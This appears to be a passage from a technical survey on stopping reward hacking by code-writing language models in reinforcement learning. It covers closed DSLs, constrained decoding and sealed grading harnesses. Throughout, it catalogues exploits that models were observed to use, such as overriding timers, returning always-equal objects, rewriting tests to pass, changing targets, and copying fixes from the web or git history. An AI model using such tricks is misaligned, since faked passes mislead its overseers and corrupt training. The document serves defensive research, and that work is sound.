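Lin and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many of these a closed language would have prevented, though the paper doesn't give one. Overriding a timer and opening a stream both require access to the host program, and caching requires memory that outlasts a single run. A closed DSL that provides neither would make all three impossible to express. Together they account for 301 of the 589 flagged submissions, or 51%.

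This calculation assumes that no submission appears under two headings. The four counts add up to 560, which leaves 29 for three rarer kinds of exploit. That fits the assumption, but Lin and colleagues don't say whether the categories overlap. The conclusion largely holds even if they do. If 259 submissions lowered precision, the other 330, or 56%, must have relied entirely on other exploits, and those in the count all need host features or lasting memory.

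The effect on a model in training could be smaller. NVIDIA's agents were searching for fast programs, whereas a policy trained on the reward might rely on different exploits. It might also lower precision more often once the other exploits were gone.

An ordinary type checker would miss a program that computes in lower precision and converts the result back to a 32-bit number at the end. To prevent this, the language would have to leave out conversions to smaller formats, or give each value a type that records the lowest precision used to compute it. It would also have to fix the precision of matrix multiplication, because NVIDIA GPUs can multiply 32-bit inputs in a faster, less exact mode called TF32. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes programs that tried to change such settings for the whole process, including the evaluation.

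A complete ban on lower precision would reject some honest work. Lin and colleagues allow it when the output stays within tight tolerances, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. A designer could instead set the permitted precision for each problem.

### Taking the host program away from the model

A DSL embedded in Python restricts very little if the model also writes the Python around it. Some agents in NVIDIA's experiments stored compiled machine code as text inside their submissions and loaded it at run time, which defeated any review of the source code. A ban on PyTorch's operators wouldn't necessarily have covered this trick.

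The language is easier to choose if the designer starts from what a legitimate GPU kernel needs to do, which is read input arrays, do arithmetic and write output arrays. The harness can do everything else, using code that the designer writes and the model can't change.

| Exploit | What it uses | What a closed design does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the existing operator | Names from PyTorch | Provides only smaller operations, such as loads, stores and arithmetic |
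| Hiding work from the timer | Streams and threads | Lets only the harness launch GPU kernels |
| Returning a cached result | Memory that outlasts a run | Gives each run fresh memory |
| Overriding the timer | Access to the harness's Python objects | Provides no names for anything outside the program |
| Returning a lazy object | Python classes | Makes the GPU kernel write numbers into an array that the harness supplies |
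| Using leftover reference output | Uninitialised memory | Fills the output array with invalid values before each run |

The last line describes a fix to the harness that would also work with an open language. The other five depend at least partly on restricting what the model can write.

Most benchmark designers have kept the open language and strengthened the checks. *CANN Bench* (2026) defends against many of the same exploits on Huawei's Ascend chips, including calls to existing libraries and tampering with timers. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each GPU kernel inside a working AI system, where a stale or incomplete result corrupts later computations. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests and a fairer speed baseline, then uses two language models to look for remaining hacks.

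### A small language that still needs a host

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji et al., 2026) presents μCUTLASS, a language that comes close to a closed design, although it was designed to save time. It gives a model access to CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of templates for GPU kernels. The model names an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and chooses the number formats, how to divide up the work, and any further steps to apply to the result. The grammar is about 170 lines long, and most programs are 10 to 20 lines. A compiler converts each program into a typed description, rejects combinations that the hardware can't run, and generates the C++ code.

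The published list of features includes no way to open a stream or change a timer, but the model can do both in the C++ file it writes to include the generated code. That file starts out with a call to PyTorch that the model is supposed to replace. Hari and colleagues therefore kept three detectors. One flags running times more than 10% below the hardware limit, another uses a language model to review the code, and a third searches the profiler's log for programs that ran only library GPU kernels. They found that without this filtering, the reported speedups would have been inflated by up to 1.9 times.

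To restrict the model further, the harness could generate a fixed C++ file and accept only a μCUTLASS program from the model. Hari and colleagues say that once the compiler accepts a program, the main remaining task is to verify that the model has connected it correctly to the rest of the code. Under this design, the harness would make that connection instead of the model.

A designer would still have to examine the language for gaps. μCUTLASS lets the model write custom expressions for the steps that follow the main operation. If a compiler pasted such an expression unchecked into the C++ code, the model could use it to write arbitrary C++. To prevent this, the compiler would have to parse the expression and allow only arithmetic on named inputs.

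The choice of building blocks also determines what counts as delegation. In μCUTLASS, matrix multiplication is a single command that calls a template written by NVIDIA's engineers. This is reasonable if the goal is a fast program, but a model restricted to the language couldn't learn to write matrix multiplication from loads and stores. A language with only loads and stores would be harder for the model to use, and more of its early attempts might fail. It would also allow methods the library's designers hadn't thought of.

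In Hari and colleagues' experiments, models wrote faster programs when they had the higher-level language, μCUTLASS. On 59 KernelBench problems with the same number of attempts, GPT-5-mini's programs went from an average of 0.40 times PyTorch's speed to 1.27 times, and those of the stronger GPT-5.2 went from 2.04 to 2.85 times. These averages exclude flagged programs. The experiments didn't test a fully closed version of the language, because the models could still write ordinary CUDA when μCUTLASS lacked something they needed.

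A closed version would also still allow one exploit that Hari and colleagues often saw. One KernelBench problem multiplies matrices, reduces each row to its largest value, and then subtracts the row's average. Each row then contains one number, which equals its average, so the subtraction gives zero, and the final step leaves zero unchanged. A program can skip the multiplication, write zeros and pass every test. No sensible language could forbid this answer, just as none could forbid the empty list in the sorting example. Hari and colleagues dropped the problem from their evaluation.

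### Asking the model to fill one typed slot

Two earlier DeepMind systems, both cited by Hari and colleagues, gave the model much less to write. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It treated this as a game on a three-dimensional array that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move is three lists of whole numbers from −2 to 2. Multiplying every combination of entries, one from each list, produces another three-dimensional array, which the game subtracts from the first. If every entry in the array is zero after 47 moves, those moves describe a correct algorithm with 47 multiplications.

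For two four-by-four matrices, a move consists of three lists of 16 entries, and each entry has five possible values, which gives about 10³³ possible moves. Despite its size, this output language contains nothing that could change the score or call an existing algorithm. Every game that ends at zero yields a correct method, and the number of moves is what the researchers wanted to reduce.

FunSearch (2024) used a language model to write one Python function inside a program that researchers had already written. One problem was to find the largest possible set of points, in a particular kind of grid, with no three on a line. The function took a point and returned its priority as a number. The surrounding program added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line, so even a bad function produced a valid set, though possibly a small one.

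The slot's type restricted only what the function received and returned. The code inside was still Python, which can access things outside its own function unless a sandbox prevents it. AlphaTensor's moves needed no sandbox because they were lists of numbers, not programs.

A GPU version could fix the host program and have the model write the body of one GPU kernel, with its input and output types already set. This would suit the single-operation problems in KernelBench, which all need roughly the same host program. Problems with several operations are harder because part of the skill is deciding how many kernels to use and which operations to combine. If the designer fixed that plan in advance, the model couldn't find a better one. The language would instead need a typed way to describe the sequence of kernels, as μCUTLASS has for some multi-stage programs, and the harness would still launch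 them.

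## Enforcing a grammar: blocking tokens or rejecting outputs

The training system can enforce the designer's chosen output language by blocking tokens or by rejecting finished outputs. Either way, the model can't earn reward with a forbidden output, but the two methods give it different attempts to learn from and have different side effects.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid texts. A very small one might allow a number, or two valid expressions joined by a plus sign and enclosed in brackets. Under this grammar "(3 + 4)" is valid and "(3 +" is not, but "(3 +" can still become valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* defines the prefix language of a language L as the set of all such beginnings:

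Lᵖ = {s : some continuation s′ makes s followed by s′ a text in L}

A constrained decoder keeps the text inside the prefix language at every step:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The decoder draws a token and checks whether the text so far, with that token added, is in the prefix language.
3. If it isn't, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to one, and draws again.
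4. If it is, the decoder adds the token to the text and returns to the first step.
5. The decoder accepts the end-of-text token only when the text is a complete member of L.

Many systems work out all the forbidden tokens at once and remove them together, which is called applying a mask. If α is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token with probability p ends up with probability p/α. Suppose that after "(3 +" the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3, an opening bracket 0.1, and forbidden tokens the remaining 0.6. Then α is 0.4, and the mask raises "4" to 0.75 and the bracket to 0.25.

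An ordinary parser can't decide which tokens to block, because it only checks finished programs and would reject "(3 +", which could still become valid, along with text that couldn't. Tokens also don't match a grammar's symbols one to one, since a single token may contain a closing bracket, a comma and a space. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) deals with this by analysing the vocabulary and the grammar together in advance, so the decoder can find the allowed tokens quickly.

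A grammar can exclude a keyword, a kind of statement or a fixed list of names. For example, Kevin gave zero reward to outputs that contained `try` or `pass`, but a grammar could have prevented the model from writing them. A grammar can't generally check that a program declares a variable before using it, or that a function receives the kind of value it expects.

### Adding types

Those checks belong to a type system. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* found that failed type checks caused 94% of compilation errors in the TypeScript programs it examined, and syntax caused the other 6%. In one of the paper's examples, a model is writing a function to decide whether a piece of text is an integer. The model has converted the text into a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` expects text.

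| Next characters | Problem | Syntax filter | Type filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Breaks off inside the brackets | Blocks | Blocks |
| `ber` | Makes `number`, a name the program never declared | Allows | Blocks |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function | Allows | Blocks |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs text | Allows | Blocks |
| `.toString()` | None | Allows | Allows |

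To allow the last continuation, the filter has to establish that a number can still be converted to text. It searches a graph whose points are types and whose connections are operations, and finds a path from "number" through `.toString` to "text". It runs this search whenever the program contains a partial expression, and allows only characters that begin a path to the required type.

The type filter's record of declared names is its most useful part for preventing cheating. If the designer declares no function for reading files or ending the process, the model can't call one by name. The record must also cover properties. In JavaScript, which TypeScript compiles to, every ordinary function has a `constructor` property that can be used to turn text into running code, so a filter that allowed it would let the model run any code.

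Neither filter checks whether a program is correct. A function meant to recognise integers can consist of `return true;`, which is grammatical and has the right type. A table of hard-coded answers is also well typed, so tests are still needed to catch wrong answers.

The type filter's effect on honest work is disputed. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* found that it more than halved compilation errors and raised the share of correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote or translated code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same filter on the same six models, with ten runs per setting on one of the benchmarks, and got the opposite result. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the filter and 72.3% with it at the lowest level of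 randomness. The filter did not significantly increase the share of correct programs in any setting.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to the filter supporting only part of TypeScript. It excludes imports, types defined in the program, and forward references, where a function calls a helper defined further down. When a model writes the main function first, the filter blocks the call to the undefined helper, and the model generates increasingly odd code until it runs out of time or tokens.

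They then varied how much of the language a syntax filter covered. A complete filter increased the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model, while incomplete filters cut the share by up to 97%. So before training with a mask, a designer should run a large set of known correct programs through it. Each program the mask blocks is a false rejection, and the same block during generation may send the model off course for much of the remaining output.

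### How masking distorts the model's choices

Even a complete filter changes which valid outputs the model writes, because it checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations of A are valid, while all its continuations of B are. Both starts can lead to a valid text, so the mask allows both and the model still picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces the model into continuations it would have written only 1% of the time.

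Now suppose the model writes freely and we keep only the valid outputs. Of all outputs, a fraction 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 are valid and start with A, and 0.1 are valid and start with B. Outputs starting with A therefore make up 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of the valid outputs, compared with 90% under masking.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that a complete output's probability under the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the α's at every step. The valid outputs that start with A have an original probability of 0.009 and pass through one step where α is 0.01, so their probability under the mask is 0.009/0.01, which is the same 90%. The mask therefore favours outputs that pass through steps where the model gave high probability to forbidden tokens.

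This matters when the grammar forbids a cheat that the model habitually uses. A model that usually delegates to a library may still write the lines that lead up to the library call. The mask then blocks the call, and what the model writes instead may be neither a cheat nor a sensible program. The model could rarely produce an honest solution that begins differently, even if it is well able to write one.

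Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* by asking a model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. About 90% of its outputs did end in 1. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, that fell to 30%. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced it to add four more zeros.

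### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to draw complete outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones until one is valid. This reproduces the model's true distribution over valid outputs. The example with A and B takes about nine draws on average, but a long program in an unfamiliar language could take too many to be practical.

Park and colleagues give the formula for doing the same thing one token at a time. The decoder should multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a valid text. An ordinary mask treats that chance as 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. ASAp starts with the ordinary mask and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. If the invalid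 continuations of A all fail on the next token, one sample that starts with A lowers ASAp's estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. The next sample then has only an 8% chance of starting with A.

Real grammars need many more samples. Park and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on small program-writing problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and the ordinary mask 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and the mask 363 times, because ASAp had barely begun to converge and the mask's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. ASAp is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, since each update changes the model's probabilities and makes the recorded estimates out of date.

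*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model instead of changing the decoder. For each input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and a search for high-probability outputs adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output without the mask, based on how likely the output is given the input and how likely the input is given the output. Training compares each output's score with the average of the other three. It needs no correct answers, and afterwards the model can decode under an ordinary mask.

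They tested it with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into a written notation for sign language, sorting scientific abstracts into fields, and listing the names in a text. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher than those of the untrained model under the same mask. The smallest model's translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0 out of 100. On the name task, the largest model improved from 75.2 to 78.7, but the untrained model reached 85.7 when it searched through several candidates for each answer.

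GrammarRL's rewards are themselves proxies that a model can exploit. Training with only the first score favoured valid outputs that conveyed little about the input, and training with only the second lowered the largest model's result on names to 59.7. Tuccio and colleagues note that a new grammar requires new training, and they leave programming languages to future work. Retraining after each new ban could be expensive for a designer who expects to keep adding bans as exploits appear.

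### What the model learns from each method

In the earlier group of eight attempts, seven were honest and failed, and one cheated and passed. The table shows how different kinds of rejection change the advantages.

| Treatment of the cheat | Cheat's advantage | Each honest failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, reward 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Rejected, reward 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, reward 0, and one honest attempt passes | −0.38 | −0.38 |
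| Rejected, penalty of −1 | −2.65 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the model learns nothing from the group. Rejection keeps the cheat from becoming more likely but doesn't make it less likely, so the model will keep trying it. The update moves the model away from the cheat only when an honest attempt passes, as in the third row.

A penalty discourages the cheat straight away, but it also reinforces all seven honest failures, because they now score above average. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so −0.1 gives the same advantages as −1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the average without dividing, so the size would matter there.

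Blocking prevents the cheat, and the model makes another attempt in its place. Suppose a model cheats in half of its attempts, and its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. With rejection, about 18% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one honest pass for the model to learn from. If blocking turned every cheat into an ordinary honest attempt, that figure would rise to 34%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the distortion described above is likely to make some of the replacement attempts worse than ordinary ones.

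Penalising an action where it is invalid can also make a model less likely to use it where it is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which some actions, such as descending a staircase, are possible in only a few places. An agent without a mask tries to descend in corridors, where this achieves nothing, and training makes the action less likely. Because the same network parameters serve every location, the action also becomes less likely on staircases, even before the agent has reached one. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this probability falls exponentially with training. A language model penalised for using a command in one part of a program might similarly stop using it where it belongs, though their experiments didn't include language models.

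Masking avoids this problem, but the network does worse if the mask is later removed, as with the harvesting agents described earlier. To prepare the network for that, Zabounidis and colleagues also trained it to predict which actions are valid. The agent scored 43.2 using its own predictions and 43.9 using the true mask.

A middle option is for a grammar checker to mark each bad token as the model writes it, so that the reward applies to that token instead of the whole program. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, combined this signal with others, including style checks and a robot simulator, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 80 robot-programming tasks, the number of programs that failed with a Python error dropped from 77 to 11, and the number of solved tasks rose from 0 to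 14. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the grammar signal from the rest, but it suggests that a model can learn most of a grammar from rewards, which is useful if it must later work without a mask. Because the model may still break the grammar, preventing reward hacking also requires the final check to reject invalid programs.

### Updating the policy that wrote the output

Masking tokens changes the policy, because the outputs come from the model's probabilities after masking. The training update has to use those same probabilities. This is easy to get wrong because the software that generates text is often separate from the software that trains the model.

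GRPO and similar methods multiply each token's update by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the allowed tokens total 0.04, so the mask raises the token's probability to 0.5. If the generator records 0.5 and the trainer computes 0.02, the ratio is 0.04. A successful attempt then has only 4% of its proper influence through that token, and a failed attempt has none, because these methods stop lowering a token's probability once its ratio falls a set distance below 1.

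*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same mismatch with a different mask, one that removes the least likely tokens to improve the quality of the text. The fix is to save the mask from generation and apply it again during training. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) takes an equivalent approach for a model that picks a conversational strategy from a fixed list and then writes a reply. It computes the strategy's old and new probabilities over the same permitted labels, and the reply's over the whole vocabulary.

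If the trainer leaves the mask out of both halves of the ratio, the ratio still starts at 1 and nothing looks wrong. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls this naive masking, because the policy that acts is not the one the update improves. Huang and Ontañón illustrate the difference with four equally likely actions, one of them blocked by the mask. If the model takes an allowed action and earns a reward of 1, the correct update raises that action's score by 0.67, lowers the scores of the other two allowed actions by 0.33 each and leaves the blocked action's score unchanged. The naive update raises the chosen action's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each, including the blocked action's.

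For an attempt with a negative advantage, the signs reverse, and the naive update raises the score of the blocked action. If that action is a cheat, training on honest failures strengthens the model's tendency to cheat, while the mask keeps the change from showing in its outputs. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the effects roughly cancel at the first token, where all attempts share the same context. At later tokens they may not cancel, because some partial programs occur only in failed attempts.

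In Huang and Ontañón's harvesting game, naive masking worked well on small maps and earned the most reward on the smallest. But the policy changed much more sharply between updates than it did with correct masking. On the largest map, agents trained with naive masking needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

GrammarRL breaks the rule by design, sampling under the mask but computing its loss from the unmasked probabilities. It does this because rescaling can make an output look likely when the model would hardly ever have written it without the mask. The method aims to raise the unmasked probability of good valid outputs, so that the mask has less to remove. It also penalises drift away from the original model. Using the unmasked probabilities is reasonable for teaching a model a format. When the mask is meant to block a cheat, the correct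 update, which uses the masked probabilities, is safer because it doesn't raise the blocked token's probability after a failure.

### Choosing a method, and leaving the reasoning free

Blocking works best when a program can check the rules completely on unfinished text, when the model would otherwise break them often, and when the mask will stay in place after training. A small closed DSL usually meets the first condition. Rejection works better for rules that apply only to a finished program, such as a requirement that the main class reach a GPU kernel. It is also safer when the filter has gaps, because a false rejection wastes one attempt, whereas a mask with the same gap can cause the kind of rambling Biagiola and colleagues observed.

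Rejection may also be faster. *RL-Struct* (2025) found that a popular masking library produced almost perfectly valid output but took up to six times as long, although the slowdown depends heavily on the software and the grammar. The two methods also combine well. A mask can enforce the simple rules while the model writes, and a stricter check can then reject any finished program that fails it.

With either method, designers usually apply the grammar only to the final answer and let the model reason in ordinary language first. A grammar for GPU programs does not allow a sentence about which loop to reorder, so masking from the first token would block the model's reasoning as well as its cheats, which can reduce accuracy considerably. Reasoning freely first also reduces the distortion, because once the model has planned a valid solution, the tokens the grammar allows are more likely to be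 the ones it would have written anyway. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* builds on this by having the model write an unconstrained draft before the constrained output.

The decoder leaves the mask off until the model writes a marker that opens the answer, then applies it until the end. During training, probabilities are computed over the full vocabulary for reasoning tokens and over only the allowed tokens for answer tokens. The exploits stay blocked as long as the harness runs only what the model wrote under the mask. The decoder should therefore record where the mask starts and pass the text from that point directly to the harness. If the harness instead searched the whole output for something that looked like a program, it could run a forbidden one that the model had written in its reasoning.

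## Keeping the model's code away from the tests

Some tasks, such as repairing a real software project, need a full programming language rather than a small DSL. The model can then write almost anything, so the restriction has to come from the harness. The harness must run and test the model's code without letting that code change the test result or find the answer.

### A model that can edit its own test

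Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a very simple version of the problem. The model has to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once. Given 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 14, it could answer 2 + 3 × 4. One Python file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second contains the function that checks the answer. The model can rewrite both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the check returns True. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle.

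Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and two of them learned to cheat. Before starting reinforcement learning in a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the editable check, including cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to cheat in the first experiment, cheated on 96.3% of problems by the end of the second. Llama 3.1-8B was the only model with seven or eight billion parameters that still didn't cheat.

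Nearly every time Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it replaced the check with one that always returned True. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, never touched the test file. Instead, on about 60% of problems, it changed the target to a number it could reach. A read-only test file would have stopped the larger model but not the smaller one. To stop both, the harness has to keep its own copy of the puzzle and accept only an arithmetic expression from the model. It should also parse that expression itself, because Python's `eval` would also run other code.

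Khalifa and colleagues also tried leaving the files editable and reducing the reward for any attempt that tampered with them. Cheating fell below 20%, and the true reward kept improving. Tampering is easy to detect here because every cheat changes something that an honest solution leaves alone. It would be harder to detect in a software project, where honest work changes many files. Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data worked better. Cheating was near zero, and the true reward was about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Designers should therefore also seal the harness they use to collect fine-tuning data.

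Training with a leaky harness can also lead a model to cheat on other tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned and trained on the puzzles, it was tested on HumanEval problems, where it couldn't edit the tests. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. Most of these hard-coded the expected results.

### Separate processes and results computed outside

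If the grader runs in the same process as the model's program, the program can read and change the grader's memory. METR found several ways in which OpenAI's o3 exploited this. In one, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported success. In another, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel, and its program looked up the reference answer by searching the running Python process, where the grader had already computed it. Both exploits fail if the model's program runs in its own process, without access to the grader's memory, and receives only its input.

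METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. This may be because the models could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder.

A separate process doesn't help if the harness accepts whatever it returns. In a third example, o3 returned an object that redefined equality, so comparing it with the correct answer always gave "equal". To prevent this, the model's process should return only plain data, such as numbers or text, and the harness should do the comparison in its own process. To stop the early exit, the harness should record a failure if no result arrives, even when the program exits with a success status.

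The grade needs protection as well. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reads each grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file, which the agent could have altered. It also checks that the grader program is unchanged and stops any processes the agent left running.

For software projects, many teams grade in a second sandbox. When the model finishes, the trainer extracts the model's edits as a patch, applies it to a clean copy of the project in the second sandbox, and runs the tests there. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that works this way and created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. *One to More, More to One* (2026) points out that newly installed packages, long-running processes and edits to visible tests can't carry over into the second sandbox. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, offers the same arrangement,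 but its verifier receives only copied files, so it couldn't check, for example, whether a server the agent had started was still running.

Even in a new sandbox, unit tests usually load the project's code into the process that runs them, so a patch can interfere with the testing software. One agent at Amazon bypassed the tests by adding a test-configuration file. Yan and colleagues now leave such files out of the patch. A stricter harness could run the project in a separate process and test it only through its inputs and outputs, but many projects have tests that call individual functions directly.

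### Read-only and hidden tests

How much a model cheats also depends on whether it can read or edit the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. In some tasks, they changed one expected value, so that a function described as returning 4 had to return 5. In others, they added a second test that required a different result for the same input. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

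The harder tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. When tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. When the tests instead had one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76%. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of change.

The models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for them, returning objects that counted as equal to anything, or keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

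Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access to tests | Cheating on the impossible tasks | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | About half the tasks for GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1, but special cases and false equality remain | High |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

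Read-only access stops the model from tampering with the grader by editing the tests. Hiding the tests also prevents most hard-coding, because the model doesn't know which values to return. The few remaining passes mostly came from solutions general enough to satisfy an unexpected test. But hiding the tests made honest work harder, probably because the models could no longer use them to find mistakes or clarify an ambiguous description. In training, that would leave fewer groups with an honest pass to learn from. A designer could show the model some tests and use others to decide the reward, although some hard-coding would still occur.

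Giving models feedback involves a similar trade-off. Letting them resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving models a way to report a faulty task and stop cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Opus 4.1. Training would give a model little incentive to use this option if a report earned the same zero reward as a failure.

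These rates don't predict how often a model would cheat on tasks it could solve honestly. But training sets can accidentally include tasks with faulty tests, and a model can earn reward on those tasks only by cheating.

### Tests restored before grading

Programmers often add or update tests when fixing a bug, so making every test file read-only can block legitimate work. Many harnesses therefore let the model edit the tests and restore the originals before grading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's o4-mini had edited test code on eight tasks, and four other models had each done so on one or two. None of these edits improved the models' scores, because the scoring system had restored the original tests.

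This protection covers only the files that the harness replaces. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, warns that edits to any other test file can still change the score. Restoring the tests also doesn't prevent cheats in the program itself. In one case that CAISI found, a bug made an internal check fail, so o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug, and its solution passed.

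### No network

Cutting off network access removes the easiest way for a model to look up answers, because many training and test tasks come from bugs whose fixes are already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives more detail on Cursor's comparison of standard and strict harnesses. An automated auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found that in 57% of them the model had copied the fix almost word for word from the web. With restricted internet access and a sealed version history, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

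Cursor's strict harness still lets the model download packages from approved registries, which can leave a gap. CAISI saw o3 use a package manager to install the latest version of a library it had to repair, and then read the corrected source code. A registry limited to versions older than the bug would close this gap. CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations offline, but to allow package installation and selected websites for cybersecurity tasks. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) preinstalls the packages that the tests need and enforces the network rules from a separate container that the agent can't modify.

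Blocking the network makes models less successful at looking up fixes, but it doesn't make them try less often. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks with and without network access. They counted both looking up a fix and rewriting one from memory as shortcuts. The table gives percentages of all runs, first with the network on and then with it off.

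| Model | Attempted a shortcut | Passed with the help of a shortcut | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7 → 58.7 | 35.7 → 15.2 | 80.6 → 71.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 → 83.3 | 63.9 → 18.6 | 87.7 → 75.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 → 91.0 | 72.1 → 26.3 | 89.6 → 76.9 |

Three language models judged each run by majority vote and agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes. Ludwig and colleagues had already removed later commits from the version history, so many of the remaining successes were probably fixes that the model remembered from its original training, and no sandbox can block those.

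Telling the models to work independently did more to reduce attempts, which fell to between 9% and 14%. METR's requests not to cheat, by contrast, barely affected o3. The instruction from Ludwig and colleagues named the forbidden sources, which may have helped, but the models and the kinds of cheating also differed. Neither result shows that an instruction would keep working during training, where a successful lookup would still earn the full reward. Ludwig and colleagues also say that prompts can't replace strict isolation.

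A network block can also fail without anyone noticing. In one check, Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet, because the software that created them hadn't installed the rules. In another, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside the sandboxes, and so could have changed a grade. Their service now requires a password-like token for each sandbox and tests the outbound connection before grading.

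Blocking the network can cause false rejections. When Yan and colleagues blocked outbound traffic, 11 of the 500 reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified received a different verdict. Before training, they now check that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty patch fails. The check removed two tasks that an empty patch could pass.

### Cleaned version history

Most software projects use Git, which stores every saved version of the project as a commit. To build a task from an old bug, a designer usually copies the whole project and moves the copy back to the commit just before the fix. As *Coding or Cheating?* explains, this doesn't delete the later commits. Even if the designer removes the branches that lead to them, the commits stay in Git's storage until a clean-up deletes them. In the Cursor audit, Opus 4.8 searched this history and extracted the fix in 9% of attempts.

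*CodeLift* (2026), a method for training coding agents, prevents this kind of answer lookup by replacing the history with a single commit and removing any link to the online copy. This also deletes the older commits, which programmers often read to understand why the code was written that way. *FrogNano* keeps the full history and has a judge look for cheating. The judge's instructions warn that false accusations most often come from confusing past commits with future ones. A designer can instead delete only the future commits, as long as the clean-up also removes them from Git's storage.

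Du and colleagues hide a project's Git history while the agent works and restore it for grading if the tests need it. The agent can change Git's settings so that some of its edits don't appear in the patch. *sudo L7* therefore ignores the project's Git settings when it collects the agent's changes.

### Limits on tool calls

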